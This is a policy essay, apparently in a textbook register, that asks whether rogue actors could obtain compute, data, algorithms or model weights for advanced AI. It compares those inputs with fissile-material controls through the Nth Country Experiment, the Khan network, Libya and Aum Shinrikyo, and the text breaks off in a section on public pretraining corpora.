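# Could a rogue actor obtain the data and computing power for advanced AI? A comparison with nuclear weapons

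## What a rogue actor would need

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI), meaning models no more than about a year behind the strongest ones the public can use, can write software, search other people's software for security holes and explain laboratory methods. Governments and researchers worry that a rogue actor could use those abilities to cause mass harm. A rogue actor is an individual, small group, criminal organisation or state under sanctions that is willing to cause mass harm or defy international restraint. One idea for stopping such actors comes from nuclear weapons. Only nine states have them, largely because fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium that every nuclear weapon needs, is hard to make and hard to hide. If advanced AI also depends on something that a few holders can keep to themselves, governments could guard that one thing and worry less about the rest.

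Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, make the comparison outright. They want governments to treat advanced AI chips the way they treat enriched uranium, and so keep them from terrorist groups and "small pariah states". Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, accept that both technologies need finite physical inputs, and then argue that the important similarities stop there. Taken apart, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

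1. Advanced AI can cause mass harm.
2. Building it takes certain inputs.
3. The holders of at least one of those inputs can keep it from rogue actors.
4. There is no way round that input.

So controls on that input are a realistic safeguard.

This section covers premises 3 and 4. The evidence for premise 1 is decent but incomplete. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 experts, describes a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. It also reports that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. The reviewers found it hard to judge how far material obstacles still stop such people. Premise 2 is difficult to dispute but vague, since much depends on which inputs are meant, how much of each, and at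 what stage.

### How developers make a language model

A language model is a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a much shorter program that uses them to predict the next token in a text (a token is about four characters of English). In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers start with random weights, feed the model trillions of tokens of text and code, and adjust the weights a little after each batch to improve its predictions. *International AI Safety Report 2026* says this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for a leading model. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text but is clumsy at doing what a user asks.

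Post-training makes the base model useful. Developers train it to imitate worked answers, then have it attempt tasks and reward the good attempts, which they identify using human ratings or, in mathematics and programming, by checking the results automatically. This stage has usually needed much less computing power than pretraining and much more human labour, although developers increasingly use other models to write the examples.

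Once a model is trained, it only has to be run. This also takes chips, and more of them when the model writes out long reasoning before it answers. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without permission and train it further.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study for the research organisation RAND (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), lists three main inputs to advanced AI: computing power (or compute), data, and algorithms, meaning the techniques and design know-how that make training work. Skilled people should count as a fourth, since much of that know-how exists only in their heads.

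Better algorithms also reduce the need for compute. Between 2012 and 2023, the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models fell by half about every eight months. At that rate, a training run that needs 1,000 chips would need only 125 two years later. Meanwhile, the leading developers increased their training compute about fivefold a year, so matching them took more and more compute. This is a problem for premise 3, because controls on chips could keep a rogue actor well behind the frontier and still fail to keep it from a particular dangerous ability as the compute needed for that ability falls.

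### How much compute training takes

A rule of thumb gives the size of a training run:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. The factor of 6 comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). To predict one token, the computer uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 operations per parameter. Working back through the model to find how each parameter should change takes about twice as many operations, which adds another 4.

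Kimi K2, a Chinese open-weight model (one whose weights anyone may download), has a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them for any given token. Only those 32 billion count toward its training compute, according to *Estimation*, the method notes of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing. *Kimi K2* (2025), the developer's technical report, gives the pretraining data as 15.5 trillion tokens. Training therefore took about 6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion, or 3 × 10²⁴, FLOP. A chip with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly that of Nvidia's H100, typically manages 30% to 50% of its peak in a large run. At 40%, a thousand such chips would need about 86 days.

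That is a modest run by industry standards, and Kimi K2 dates from 2025, so it no longer counts as advanced. Epoch AI estimates that a model first passed 10²⁶ FLOP, more than thirty times as much, in February 2025. It projected from the trend that there would be about 30 such models by the start of 2027.

The rule also covers only the final run, not the experiments that taught the developer how to do it, which can cost far more. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024 and was projected to spend $9 billion in 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported $5.6 million of compute for the final run of one well-known model, while analysts cited by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put its total hardware spending at well over $500 million. The rule is therefore best read as a minimum, roughly what a run costs someone who already has a working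 training method.

Such recipes are now public. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from a separate project despite the name, documents six models whose makers released the weights, training data, code and training logs. The largest has 375 billion parameters and uses 23 billion of them for each token. Someone who followed that recipe could skip much of the experimenting but would still need the chips.

### Five routes to the capability

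Training a model is one of five ways an actor could gain its capabilities. These ways differ in which inputs the actor can avoid.

1. Train a model from scratch. This avoids nothing. *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system this way at hundreds of millions of dollars.
2. Copy a model by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, one. The copier avoids most of the work of producing good training examples, and some of the research behind the stronger model. The copier still needs access to that model, some compute, and normally a pretrained model to start from.
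3. Download open weights. This avoids the training compute, the data, the algorithms and most of the staff. What remains is the compute to run the model, plus people who can set it up.
4. Steal the weights of a closed model. A thief avoids the same things as a downloader but has to get past the developer's security first.
5. Rent access to a model on somebody else's computers. The customer avoids every input, including the chips for running the model, and needs only money and an account.

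Distillation can be very cheap. Some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a leading model. But distillation alone cannot produce a model better than the one it copies, and the cheap form requires a model that someone else has already paid to pretrain. A rogue actor would probably download a pretrained model and fine-tune it on the leading model's outputs.

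Running a downloaded model can take much more hardware than storing it. Kimi K3, an open-weight successor to Kimi K2, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At four bits each, the weights take up about 1.4 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard disk, but Kimi (2026) recommended linking 64 or more AI chips to run the model efficiently. Smaller models need much less hardware. Two of the *K2-Horizon* models, with 32 and 36 billion parameters, are meant for people who host their own models.

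*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) explains why a model's weights are so valuable to a thief. They embody the compute, data and algorithmic work that went into the model, and a thief who has them needs only the model's architecture and enough compute to run it. A stolen training recipe is worth much less to most thieves. As Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note, it is useful only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to carry it out, although a thief without them could sell it.

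Renting leaves the actor most exposed. The provider can watch the requests, refuse some of them and close the account, none of which is possible once the weights are on the actor's own machines. (Renting chips by the hour is a different matter. It supplies compute for the other routes.)

None of the four inputs is necessary on every route. Large amounts of training compute matter only for the first. Downloaders and thieves need fewer chips, and renters need none of their own. Hendrycks and colleagues allow for this. Besides tracking chips, they want developers to guard their weights, governments to agree to ban the open release of the most dangerous models, and companies to block malicious use. Their proposal therefore does not depend on chip tracking alone, but it does need several quite different controls to work at the same time.

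### Four kinds of rogue actor

The routes open to a rogue actor depend on who it is. The two RAND studies sort attackers by the staff, time and money they could put into a single operation to steal from an AI developer. This gives a usable scale, although it doesn't measure the resources an attacker would have for building a model and is a poor guide to its total wealth.

| Kind of rogue actor | Money for one operation | Staff | Time |
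|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | up to about $10,000 | one | days to weeks |
| Small group | between $10,000 and $1 million | a few | weeks to months |
| Criminal organisation | up to about $1 million | about ten experienced professionals | several months |
| Sanctioned state | about $10 million, more for a top priority | about 100 or more | a year or longer |

The row for the small group is interpolated because RAND's scale jumps from one person to ten. RAND puts well-resourced terrorist organisations on the same level as criminal ones. The row for the sanctioned state follows RAND's description of leading state-backed hackers, though some sanctioned states will be less capable.

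Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. An individual, small group or gang on the scale of the first three rows could not afford that, whether or not any government controls chips. For them, premise 3 is true of compute but hardly matters, and the argument depends on premise 4, which concerns the cheaper routes. These can cost very little. Kimi launched K3 at $15 per million output tokens, so $10,000 would buy around 500 million words of output, ignoring the smaller charge for input, though the provider might refuse some requests.

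A sanctioned state, by contrast, might be able to afford to train a leading model. RAND cites an allegation that North Korea spends between $400 million and $800 million on cyber operations, which is about what such a model costs. A shortage of chips might still stop such a state, so the argument for controlling compute as governments control uranium applies mainly to states.

Much of the available evidence concerns neither sanctioned states nor terrorist groups. Kimi K2 and K3 come from a lawful Chinese company that can raise money, hire openly and sell its product. Its record shows what a well-funded firm can do from China. This is at best weak evidence of what a sanctioned state could do, and it is relevant to a terrorist group only for what such a firm makes available to download.

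### Excludable and scarce

Premise 3 requires an input to be excludable, which means that its holders can keep other people from using it. People often confuse this with scarcity, which means that there is less of an input than people want. An input can be scarce even if anyone can use it, and excludable even if it is plentiful.

Public text is hard to keep from a rogue actor, even if leading developers run short of it. Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur (2024), in *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models*, describe data as easy to copy, often non-excludable, and non-rival, meaning that one developer's use of it leaves just as much for the next. They also cite estimates that developers could exhaust the suitable public data between 2026 and 2032, and they see that shortage as a possible point of control. But the shortage would limit companies that want more text than anyone has used before,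 while a latecomer satisfied with the amount used last year could still collect what is already online.

Copying the weights of a closed model costs almost nothing, but the developer can keep everyone else from using them as long as the file stays secret. Algorithms are harder to keep secret. Workshop participants told Brass-Gershovich and colleagues that some of the most valuable ideas in the field are short enough to pass on in a casual conversation.

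Chips are scarce physical objects that work for one user at a time. Hendrycks and colleagues base their case on this, because officials can count chips, track them and stop them at a border, which nobody can do with an idea. The physical nature of chips also limits the damage when a control fails. Someone who smuggles a hundred chips past customs has only those hundred, and the next buyer has to smuggle more, whereas one leaked copy of a model's weights can supply everybody.

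## Nuclear weapons: the knowledge spread and the material did not

A nuclear weapon requires a design and fissile material. People can copy a design like any other document, but not the material. Governments have tried to guard both, and have had much less success with the designs.

### Designing a bomb from the library

In the spring of 1964, the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, asked two physicists who had just finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a bomb for an imaginary "Nth country" using only publicly available information. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The National Security Archive (2025), a research institute that publishes declassified records, has collected the project's surviving documents. The physicists could use unclassified technical help, including computer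 time. They had to put every message to the supervising committee in writing, so that no expert could give them a hint through a facial expression. They finished by December 1966, after about three person-years of work. James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the laboratory's summary, told them their device would have made "a pretty impressive bang", roughly the size of the Hiroshima explosion.

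The Nth Country Experiment shows that secrecy about designs could not be the main barrier for a government with a few good physicists, but it doesn't prove that anyone can build a bomb. Frank doubted that any three physicists would have succeeded, since these three ranked in the top quarter of American physics doctorates. They also built nothing. The historian Alex Wellerstein, in *Weekly Document 8* (2012), points out that a paper design is very far from producing the material, making the parts and assembling them without getting killed. Frank thought that a stolen blueprint would convey some basic facts, but that real understanding would be much harder to pass on.

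In 1979 the American government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article explaining the hydrogen bomb. Howard Morland, a freelance writer and anti-nuclear campaigner, had written it. The government invoked the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 and argued that publication would help other countries build such a weapon. Judge Robert Warren issued a temporary restraining order on 9 March (Warren, 1979, *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*) and granted a preliminary injunction later that month. A newspaper report at the time, *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb*, called it the first time an American court had in effect censored the press.

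The injunction lasted about six months. Charles Hansen, who had no connection to the magazine, set out the main principles in a letter, and a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed it. The government dropped its case the next day, according to *H-Bomb Scientists Suspected of Leaks*, a press report from that week. The Progressive ran Morland's article in November. The magazine's lawyers had found more than 25 earlier publications and broadcasts that stated at least one of the three disputed concepts.

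The court could stop one magazine from publishing the ideas, but not everyone else who had worked them out. Building a weapon, however, took more than these ideas. Dobson and Selden had concluded that they could not design a credible hydrogen bomb without test explosions, and no country is known to have built one from Morland's article.

### Where the money went

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, had spent about $1.9 billion by the end of 1945. *The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) puts the share spent on plants for making fissile material at some 80%. Los Alamos, where physicists designed the bombs, took 4%. The plants' share depends on what one counts. In the cost table that Brookings reproduces in *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*, the uranium enrichment plants at Oak Ridge and the plutonium works at Hanford make up 74%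 of the total, or 82% with Oak Ridge's headquarters and utilities included.

Either figure probably overstates what a later country would have to spend on material. The Americans did not know which production method would work, so they paid for several at once, and the two largest uranium plants cost around $500 million each. A later country could pay for just one method. But in the Livermore experiment two decades later, plutonium was still the largest cost. The facilities would cost an estimated $60 million to build and $10 million a year to run, with a staff of several hundred.

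Sixty million dollars in 1967 is roughly $600 million today, which is within the range of what a leading AI model costs to develop. Many governments could have afforded that, so if material was the barrier, its price can't be the only reason. The plants are also hard to build, buy and hide.

The design and final assembly of a nuclear weapon can take place in small laboratories, but making the nuclear material requires large installations or gives off traces that outsiders can detect. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) gives this as the reason monitoring has concentrated on material.

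### How inspectors account for material

Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their civilian plants. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) describes the IAEA's core task as detecting in time if a country diverts a "significant quantity" of nuclear material from civilian use.

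The agency defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of nuclear material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive "cannot be excluded". The figures allow for losses in processing.

| Material | One significant quantity |
|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% or more uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 |
| Less enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 |
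| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes |

Inspectors check a plant much as auditors check a warehouse. They take the opening stock, add what arrived, subtract what left, and compare the result with what they can measure on the site:

unaccounted for = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 200 kg of plutonium, receives 800 kg, ships 790 kg and ends with 207 kg. Three kilograms are unaccounted for. They may have been lost or stolen, or the instruments may be slightly off. A 1% error in measuring the 800 kg received would be 8 kg, a whole significant quantity. The arithmetic therefore works well for material in countable items and less well in large plants that process it in bulk, so inspectors also use seals and cameras and check operating records.

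The thresholds are open to dispute. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure. Inspectors visit often enough that a country could not divert a significant quantity between visits, so halving the figure would roughly double the number of inspections. Moore adds that the agency is chronically short of money, which makes any such change politically contentious among its members.

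A larger gap is that accounting covers only what a country declares. Inspectors largely missed Iraq's extensive secret programme until 1991. The agency responded with the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, but only in countries that consent to it.

### What Libya bought

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for the European enrichment company URENCO in the 1970s. The Arms Control Association's *Libya Adds New Pieces to Its Nuclear History* traces his first design for a centrifuge, a machine that enriches uranium, to that company. Khan helped build Pakistan's nuclear programme and later sold centrifuge technology illicitly, through a network of middlemen and workshops, to customers including Iran, Libya and North Korea.

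Libya is the best-documented one, because it renounced its weapons programme in December 2003 and let inspectors in. It had money and had been shopping for decades. In 1973 it tried to buy enrichment equipment from a French company, and the French government blocked the sale, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Libya Nuclear Overview*. It imported 2,263 tonnes of uranium concentrate from Niger between 1978 and 1981. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008) tells the rest:

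- In 1984 Khan offered centrifuge technology to a senior Libyan official, who thought it too demanding for Libya's resources and industry.
- Libya bought information from him around 1990 and felt that it had overpaid.
- In 1997 it received 20 assembled centrifuges and parts for 200 more. It got a single one through a test in October 2000.
- It then ordered 10,000 of a better type. Parts began arriving in quantity in December 2002, without the rotating parts that the machines needed to work.
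- In late 2001 or early 2002 the network also supplied documents on weapon design and manufacture.

Libya's program ended without producing any enriched uranium. The IAEA concluded that Libya could not design or make weapon components, and found no sign that anyone there had tried. The design documents would not have helped Libya much. An unnamed American official told The Washington Times (2008) that they were incomplete Chinese blueprints, which Khan had obtained through Pakistan.

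Some of this history relies on Libya's own account. The agency described Libya's statements about several parts of it as "not inconsistent" with its findings, a phrase it uses only when it has too little information to confirm them. But inspectors saw the equipment, and the main result is not in doubt.

Export controls deserve only part of the credit. The network drew on companies and people in 13 countries, including Germany, Japan and Switzerland, so a determined buyer could get round the rules for many items. Libya failed largely because it was buying pieces of an industry it did not have. Its suppliers were also unreliable, and an American official quoted by the Arms Control Association thought they might have cheated Libya over some missing parts.

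Meanwhile, the information moved easily. The IAEA found that much of the network's sensitive information, including some on weapon design, was in electronic form, and called this disturbing. Anyone in the network could have kept a copy.

### The states that succeeded

Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea did get the bomb, and each eventually produced its own fissile material. Pakistan had the designs Khan brought from Europe, equipment from foreign suppliers and, according to the same unnamed American official, Chinese weapons technology in the 1980s. It carried out nuclear tests in 1998. South Africa had uranium mines and developed its own enrichment process. It built six weapons and then dismantled them, and is the only country to have given up bombs it had made itself. North Korea extracted plutonium from the fuel of its own reactor. It froze the programme from 1994 to 2002 under an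 agreement with the United States, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

These countries were poor, isolated, or both for much of the time, but they had governments willing to spend many years on the project and engineers who could do it. Kroenig (2009), in *Exporting the Bomb*, studied why states give others sensitive nuclear help. Such help weakens the argument from excludability, because fissile material and the means to make it are excludable only as long as every holder wants to keep them from others.

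Control of material has therefore delayed sanctioned states' weapons programs. Some delays, such as Libya's, lasted long enough for the government to change its mind, but others did not.

### Aum Shinrikyo and the black market

A non-state group has no territory where it could build an enrichment plant undisturbed, so it would have to buy or steal the material. Selden, looking back at the Livermore experiment after the September 2001 attacks, thought that a terrorist group could make a bomb "if they're really technically savvy and have a lot of resources". One group came close to having both the technical skill and the resources.

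Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese religious cult with thousands of followers, including trained scientists, and hundreds of millions of dollars in assets. It had far more resources than any gang or terrorist cell that could spend a million dollars on an operation. In the early 1990s it tried to acquire a nuclear weapon. Its members made contacts in Russia, where the collapse of the Soviet Union had left nuclear workers unpaid, and one leader's notebook contained a question about the price of a warhead. The cult also bought a remote sheep station in Western Australia and prospected there for uranium. It never obtained a nuclear weapon or any fissile material.

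The cult had tried biological weapons before it sought a nuclear one. It first attempted to spread botulinum toxin, a bacterial poison, in 1990, but none of its biological attacks caused any known deaths. The cult also made the nerve agent sarin, which it used to kill eight people in Matsumoto in 1994 and at least 13 on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. The sarin attacks injured thousands.

This is only one case, and it only partly supports the usual lesson. Lack of material did stop the cult's nuclear plan at the start, and money could not solve the problem. But the cult also failed at biological weapons, where no input was as hard to get as plutonium, so lack of skill was part of the problem. The cult remained dangerous without nuclear weapons because it was pursuing other weapons too.

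The black market that Aum hoped for has stayed small, as far as anyone can tell. The IAEA keeps a database of nuclear and other radioactive material that countries report as lost, stolen, smuggled or otherwise out of control. It held 4,626 incidents for 1993 to 2025, according to Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026). Of these, 359 were probably connected with trafficking or malicious use. Only 14% of all incidents involved nuclear material, and many of the others involved radioactive sources from industry and medicine, which cannot produce a nuclear explosion.

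Most seizures of material that might be usable in a weapon involved grams. The last one to involve kilograms was in 1994. A buyer who found plutonium ten grams at a time would need 800 purchases to collect one significant quantity (8 kilograms), and would risk being caught by undercover police at each purchase.

Countries report to the database voluntarily, and nobody knows how many sales succeeded. Its yearly totals are also a poor guide to trends. Nuclear Engineering International reports 236 incidents for 2025, up from 147 in 2024, and attributes the rise to late reports of older cases. For 2024, the IAEA (2025) classed only three incidents as likely trafficking or malicious use. Such low counts can't rule out undetected thefts, but they are consistent with the fact that no terrorist group has ever been found with enough material for a bomb.

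### Why only nine?

Few countries have wanted the bomb, so the small number that acquired it is weaker evidence for the success of material controls than it first appears. Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, counts 31 countries that at least explored a weapons programme and ten that acquired deliverable weapons. Summaries of the paper differ on whether 16 or 17 launched a programme. About half of the 31 therefore stopped before launching one, and about six in ten of those that did launch one succeeded.

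That is a high success rate if fissile material was the barrier. The material could still have been the barrier if governments dropped the idea because they knew how hard it would be to get, and this must be true of some. But the count doesn't distinguish them from governments that lost interest for other reasons.

Better evidence comes from countries that could obtain the material without great difficulty. Allison and Herzog estimate that about ten technologically advanced treaty members know how to produce fissile material and have not made weapons, so something other than a lack of material must be holding them back. Alliances are part of the explanation. A study by Bleek and Lorber, cited in Gartzke and Kroenig's introduction to a collection of research on nuclear policy, found that a nuclear-armed ally's promise of protection weakens a country's incentive to get its own bomb.

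The treaty matters too, though it was weak at first. An article on Bunk, a history website, calls the early version "more signal than barrier". Six countries with active weapons programmes stayed outside it: Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa. Israel had crossed the nuclear threshold in 1967, the year before the treaty opened for signature, and India, Pakistan and South Africa built the bomb later.

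Pressure from other countries also discourages states from building nuclear weapons. A civilian nuclear industry gives a country more of the skills for a weapon, but seldom leads to one. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* explains that a civilian programme makes a secret military one easier to detect and gives the country more to lose from sanctions. Some governments have also used force. Israel destroyed a Syrian reactor in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025.

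The sharpest attack on the material explanation comes from the nuclear engineer R. Scott Kemp. *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* reviews the history of the centrifuge and argues that countries may now be able to build centrifuges on their own and in secret. *3 Questions*, from MIT News, summarises his finding that today's technology controls would not have stopped past programmes from developing centrifuges. Kemp concludes that policy may have to focus again on why countries want the bomb.

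Libya is a partial counterexample, since it had the motive and a willing seller but made almost no progress in two decades. Its failure doesn't show that countries with better engineers would also fail. Overall, controlling material seems close to decisive against non-state groups, and it delays weak states. Against capable states, it mostly gives other governments a warning that they must then act on. Most capable states don't try to build the bomb because they have decided they are better off without it.

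This last group makes it harder to use the nuclear record as a forecast for AI, for instance by treating chips as the equivalent of uranium. Only 31 countries ever seriously considered acquiring a nuclear weapon, whereas almost every government and large company wants advanced AI for ordinary commercial reasons. Controls on an AI input would therefore have to withstand far more demand than controls on fissile material ever have.

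### Does AI make a secret programme easier to hide?

AI could also weaken nuclear controls. Allison and Herzog describe a race between technologies that help a country hide a weapons programme and technologies that help others find it. They list 3D printing, simulation software and, above all, language models that could stand in for scarce specialists as aids to hiding. They list better satellites, heat sensors, and software that searches images and trade records for suspicious activity as aids to detection.

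They think the hiders' tools will improve smoothly, because companies develop them for other purposes, while detection improves in jumps, usually after a scandal such as Iraq or the Khan network. To see what follows, they give each side a score. Detection starts at 50 and hiding at 20, to reflect a consensus that detection is ahead today. The model then adds up, over ten years,

attempts per year × chance that an attempt escapes detection

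with 0.05 attempts a year, or one every twenty years. The chance of escape is close to zero while detection is well ahead and close to 90% once hiding is well ahead. It switches quickly from one to the other as the scores cross. So the result is nearly the same as 0.045 (0.05 × 90%) times the number of years in which the hiders lead, and those years follow directly from the assumed speed of progress.

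| Scenario | Initial doubling time of hiding technology | Years in the lead, out of ten | Expected undetected attempts | The same, with heavy early spending on detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited AI | 3 years | 3.7 | 0.17 | close to 0 |
| Disruptive AI | 25 months | 5.6 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Transformative AI | 7 months | 8.9 | 0.40 | 0.39 |

An expected number of 0.40 means a 33% chance of at least one undetected attempt in the decade. If governments also become bolder when they see that hiding has become easy, the expected number in the last scenario rises to 1.44 without the extra spending, which means a 76% chance of at least one.

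Allison and Herzog say the model is meant to organise the argument, not to predict anything. They are right, because the percentages mostly restate the assumed growth rates. The figure for attempts is also uncertain. It rests partly on a count of secret programmes since 1991 in Iraq, Iran, Syria and North Korea, which leaves out any programme that was never discovered. The qualitative result is more reliable. If hiding improves fast enough, it overtakes a few large upgrades to detection within a year or two, so the upgrades make little difference.

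The model does not address whether an undetected attempt ever produces a bomb. A programme could stay hidden for ten years and still get no further than Libya did. The model caps the hiders' score to represent the physical limits on making material, but the cap is high enough for them to win the race in all three scenarios without the extra spending.

Bajema and Zarka (2025), in *Revolution or Evolution?*, are less worried. In a year-long study funded by the US Defense Department, they gathered weapons experts' judgements through interviews, a survey and a workshop. They conclude that, for nuclear weapons, AI offers "efficiency, not accessibility". They argue that today's AI needs data to work on and that much of what makes a weapon hard to build is physical. They also stress that becoming more capable of building a bomb does not make a country want one.

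Both studies date from 2025, and their descriptions of what AI can do are already out of date. The physical part of Bajema and Zarka's argument is less dated. A more capable model could improve a state's plans for an enrichment plant, but the state would still have to build the plant and find uranium for it.

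## Pretraining data: what anyone can download

Any rogue actor, from an individual to a sanctioned state, can download enough cleaned pretraining data for a model of recent size for free. This data is more like the unclassified physics that the Livermore team used than like uranium. However, newer text is getting harder to collect, and some material was never put on the public web.

### Where the text comes from

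Most public training text derives from Common Crawl, a non-profit foundation that copies a large sample of the web several times a year and gives the copies away. *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026) announced a batch of 2.14 billion pages from 40 million hosts, gathered in two weeks. About 0.7 billion of the page addresses were new to the archive. Users can download the batch by adding a prefix to each line of a published list of files.

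*Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (Paris, 2026) lists nine public corpora drawn directly from Common Crawl, and adds that the web portions of the training data for GPT, Llama, Falcon and PaLM also rely on Common Crawl. The corpora differ in size mainly because their makers discard different amounts. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) starts from a pool of everything Common Crawl gathered before 2023, with little processing beyond text extraction. RedPajama-v2, one of the web corpora used in *UltraX* (2026), is much smaller. FineWeb is smaller still because its makers cleaned it and removed duplicates; *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) gives its current size. The chipmaker Nvidia publishes Nemotron-CC, which has 6.3 trillion tokens, 1.9 trillion of them written by a model. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and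 colleagues, 2026) presents a corpus of the same name that contains only text that is out of copyright or under a permissive licence.

Several developers of recent models report how much text they trained on. The table lists their totals alongside those of the public corpora. The developers' figures come from *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), *Kimi K2* and *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026).

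| Corpus or model | Trillions of tokens |
|---|---|
| Common Crawl before 2023, unfiltered (corpus) | 240 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (model) | 33 |
| RedPajama-v2 (corpus) | about 30 |
| Soofi S, the German-English model (model) | about 27 |
| JoyAI-LLM Flash (model) | 20.7 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (model) | 20 |
| FineWeb (corpus) | more than 18.5 |
| Kimi K2 (model) | 15.5 |
| Nemotron-CC, first release (corpus) | 6.3 |
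| Common Corpus (corpus) | about 2 |

These numbers are only roughly comparable. Models split text into tokens differently, and the corpora overlap, so adding FineWeb to RedPajama-v2 would count many pages twice. The totals for models also include repeated text, so a developer needs to collect less than the total. For the first phase of Soofi S, Droste and colleagues collected about 16 trillion tokens and reached 23 trillion by using the better sources several times.

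DeepSeek-V4-Pro is the best of these models for judging what advanced AI needs, because its developers estimated at release that its reasoning was three to six months behind the leading models. The companies with the strongest closed models don't publish how much pretraining data they use, and they may use more.

### From raw pages to training text

A raw web page is mostly menus, adverts and code. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* describes a typical way of cleaning it up:

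1. Software pulls out the main text and discards the rest of the page.
2. Simple rules block known malicious sites and keep only documents that a language detector confidently labels as English or Chinese.
3. Another program removes near-duplicates. It computes a short fingerprint for each document, in such a way that similar documents tend to get matching fingerprints, then groups the matches and keeps one document from each group.
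4. Small language models, trained to recognise useful text, grade what remains, and the developers drop the low scorers.

Removing duplicates matters because so much web text is repeated. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) mentions a drop-down menu of month names that appeared 156,000 times in Common Crawl. The developers found it by searching for identical strings of any length. Comparing whole documents would have missed it because the surrounding pages were all different.

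Little of this is secret. *FLUX* (2026) reviews the existing methods and finds them largely alike, differing mainly in how aggressively they filter. FineWeb was built with datatrove, a public software package that other developers now use as well. A newcomer can also skip most of the work. *OPEN-1B* (2026) combined four public sources into about 450 billion tokens and relied on cleaning others had already done. It added three simple filters and removed no duplicates itself.

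Someone who wanted to grade the text again could estimate the price. At 2 operations per parameter for each token, running a grader with 100 million parameters over 15 trillion tokens takes

2 × 100 million × 15 trillion = 3 × 10²¹ operations

An H100 chip running at 40% of its peak speed would need about 2,100 hours, which would cost about $6,000 at $3 an hour. Grading the whole 240 trillion would cost around $100,000. The actual costs could be several times higher, because small models use chips less efficiently and the earlier steps need ordinary processors. Even so, a small group could afford the smaller job, and a well-funded gang could afford the larger one.

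Filtering may matter less as training gets longer. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* compared models trained on raw text with models trained on the output of five filters. With enough passes over the data, models of 330 million parameters or more did better when trained on the raw text. The largest data pool had only 10 billion tokens, so the result may not carry over to a model a thousand times bigger. The advantage of raw text also appears only after long training, which suits a rich developer better than a rogue actor short of chips.

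### Sixty terabytes

A character of plain English takes one byte, so a token takes about four. Fifteen trillion tokens, close to what Kimi K2 used, come to

15 trillion × 4 bytes = 60 terabytes

Three 20-terabyte hard disks would hold those 60 terabytes. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) uses the same four bytes per token to calculate that a smaller model's 8 trillion tokens take up 32 terabytes. Downloading 60 terabytes takes about five and a half days over a connection of one gigabit per second, which many households can buy. The 33 trillion tokens of DeepSeek-V4-Pro would take about twelve days. Compression would shorten both downloads.

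In Common Crawl's raw archive, the compressed pages of the August 2026 crawl take up about 85 tebibytes, and *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) drew on 110 crawls. If all were that size, they would total about 10 petabytes and take more than two and a half years to download at home. Common Crawl stores the archive on Amazon's servers, so a developer can rent computers there, filter the pages and download only the result. A rogue actor who is content with a dataset someone else has filtered doesn't need the raw archive.

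### How good the public text is

A dataset's size doesn't measure its quality. The best test is a model whose makers list its training data, such as Soofi S, which a German consortium trained between March and May 2026 with money from the federal government. Droste and colleagues state that anyone can obtain about 99% of its training data. The rest is a licensed archive of German newspapers and trade magazines.

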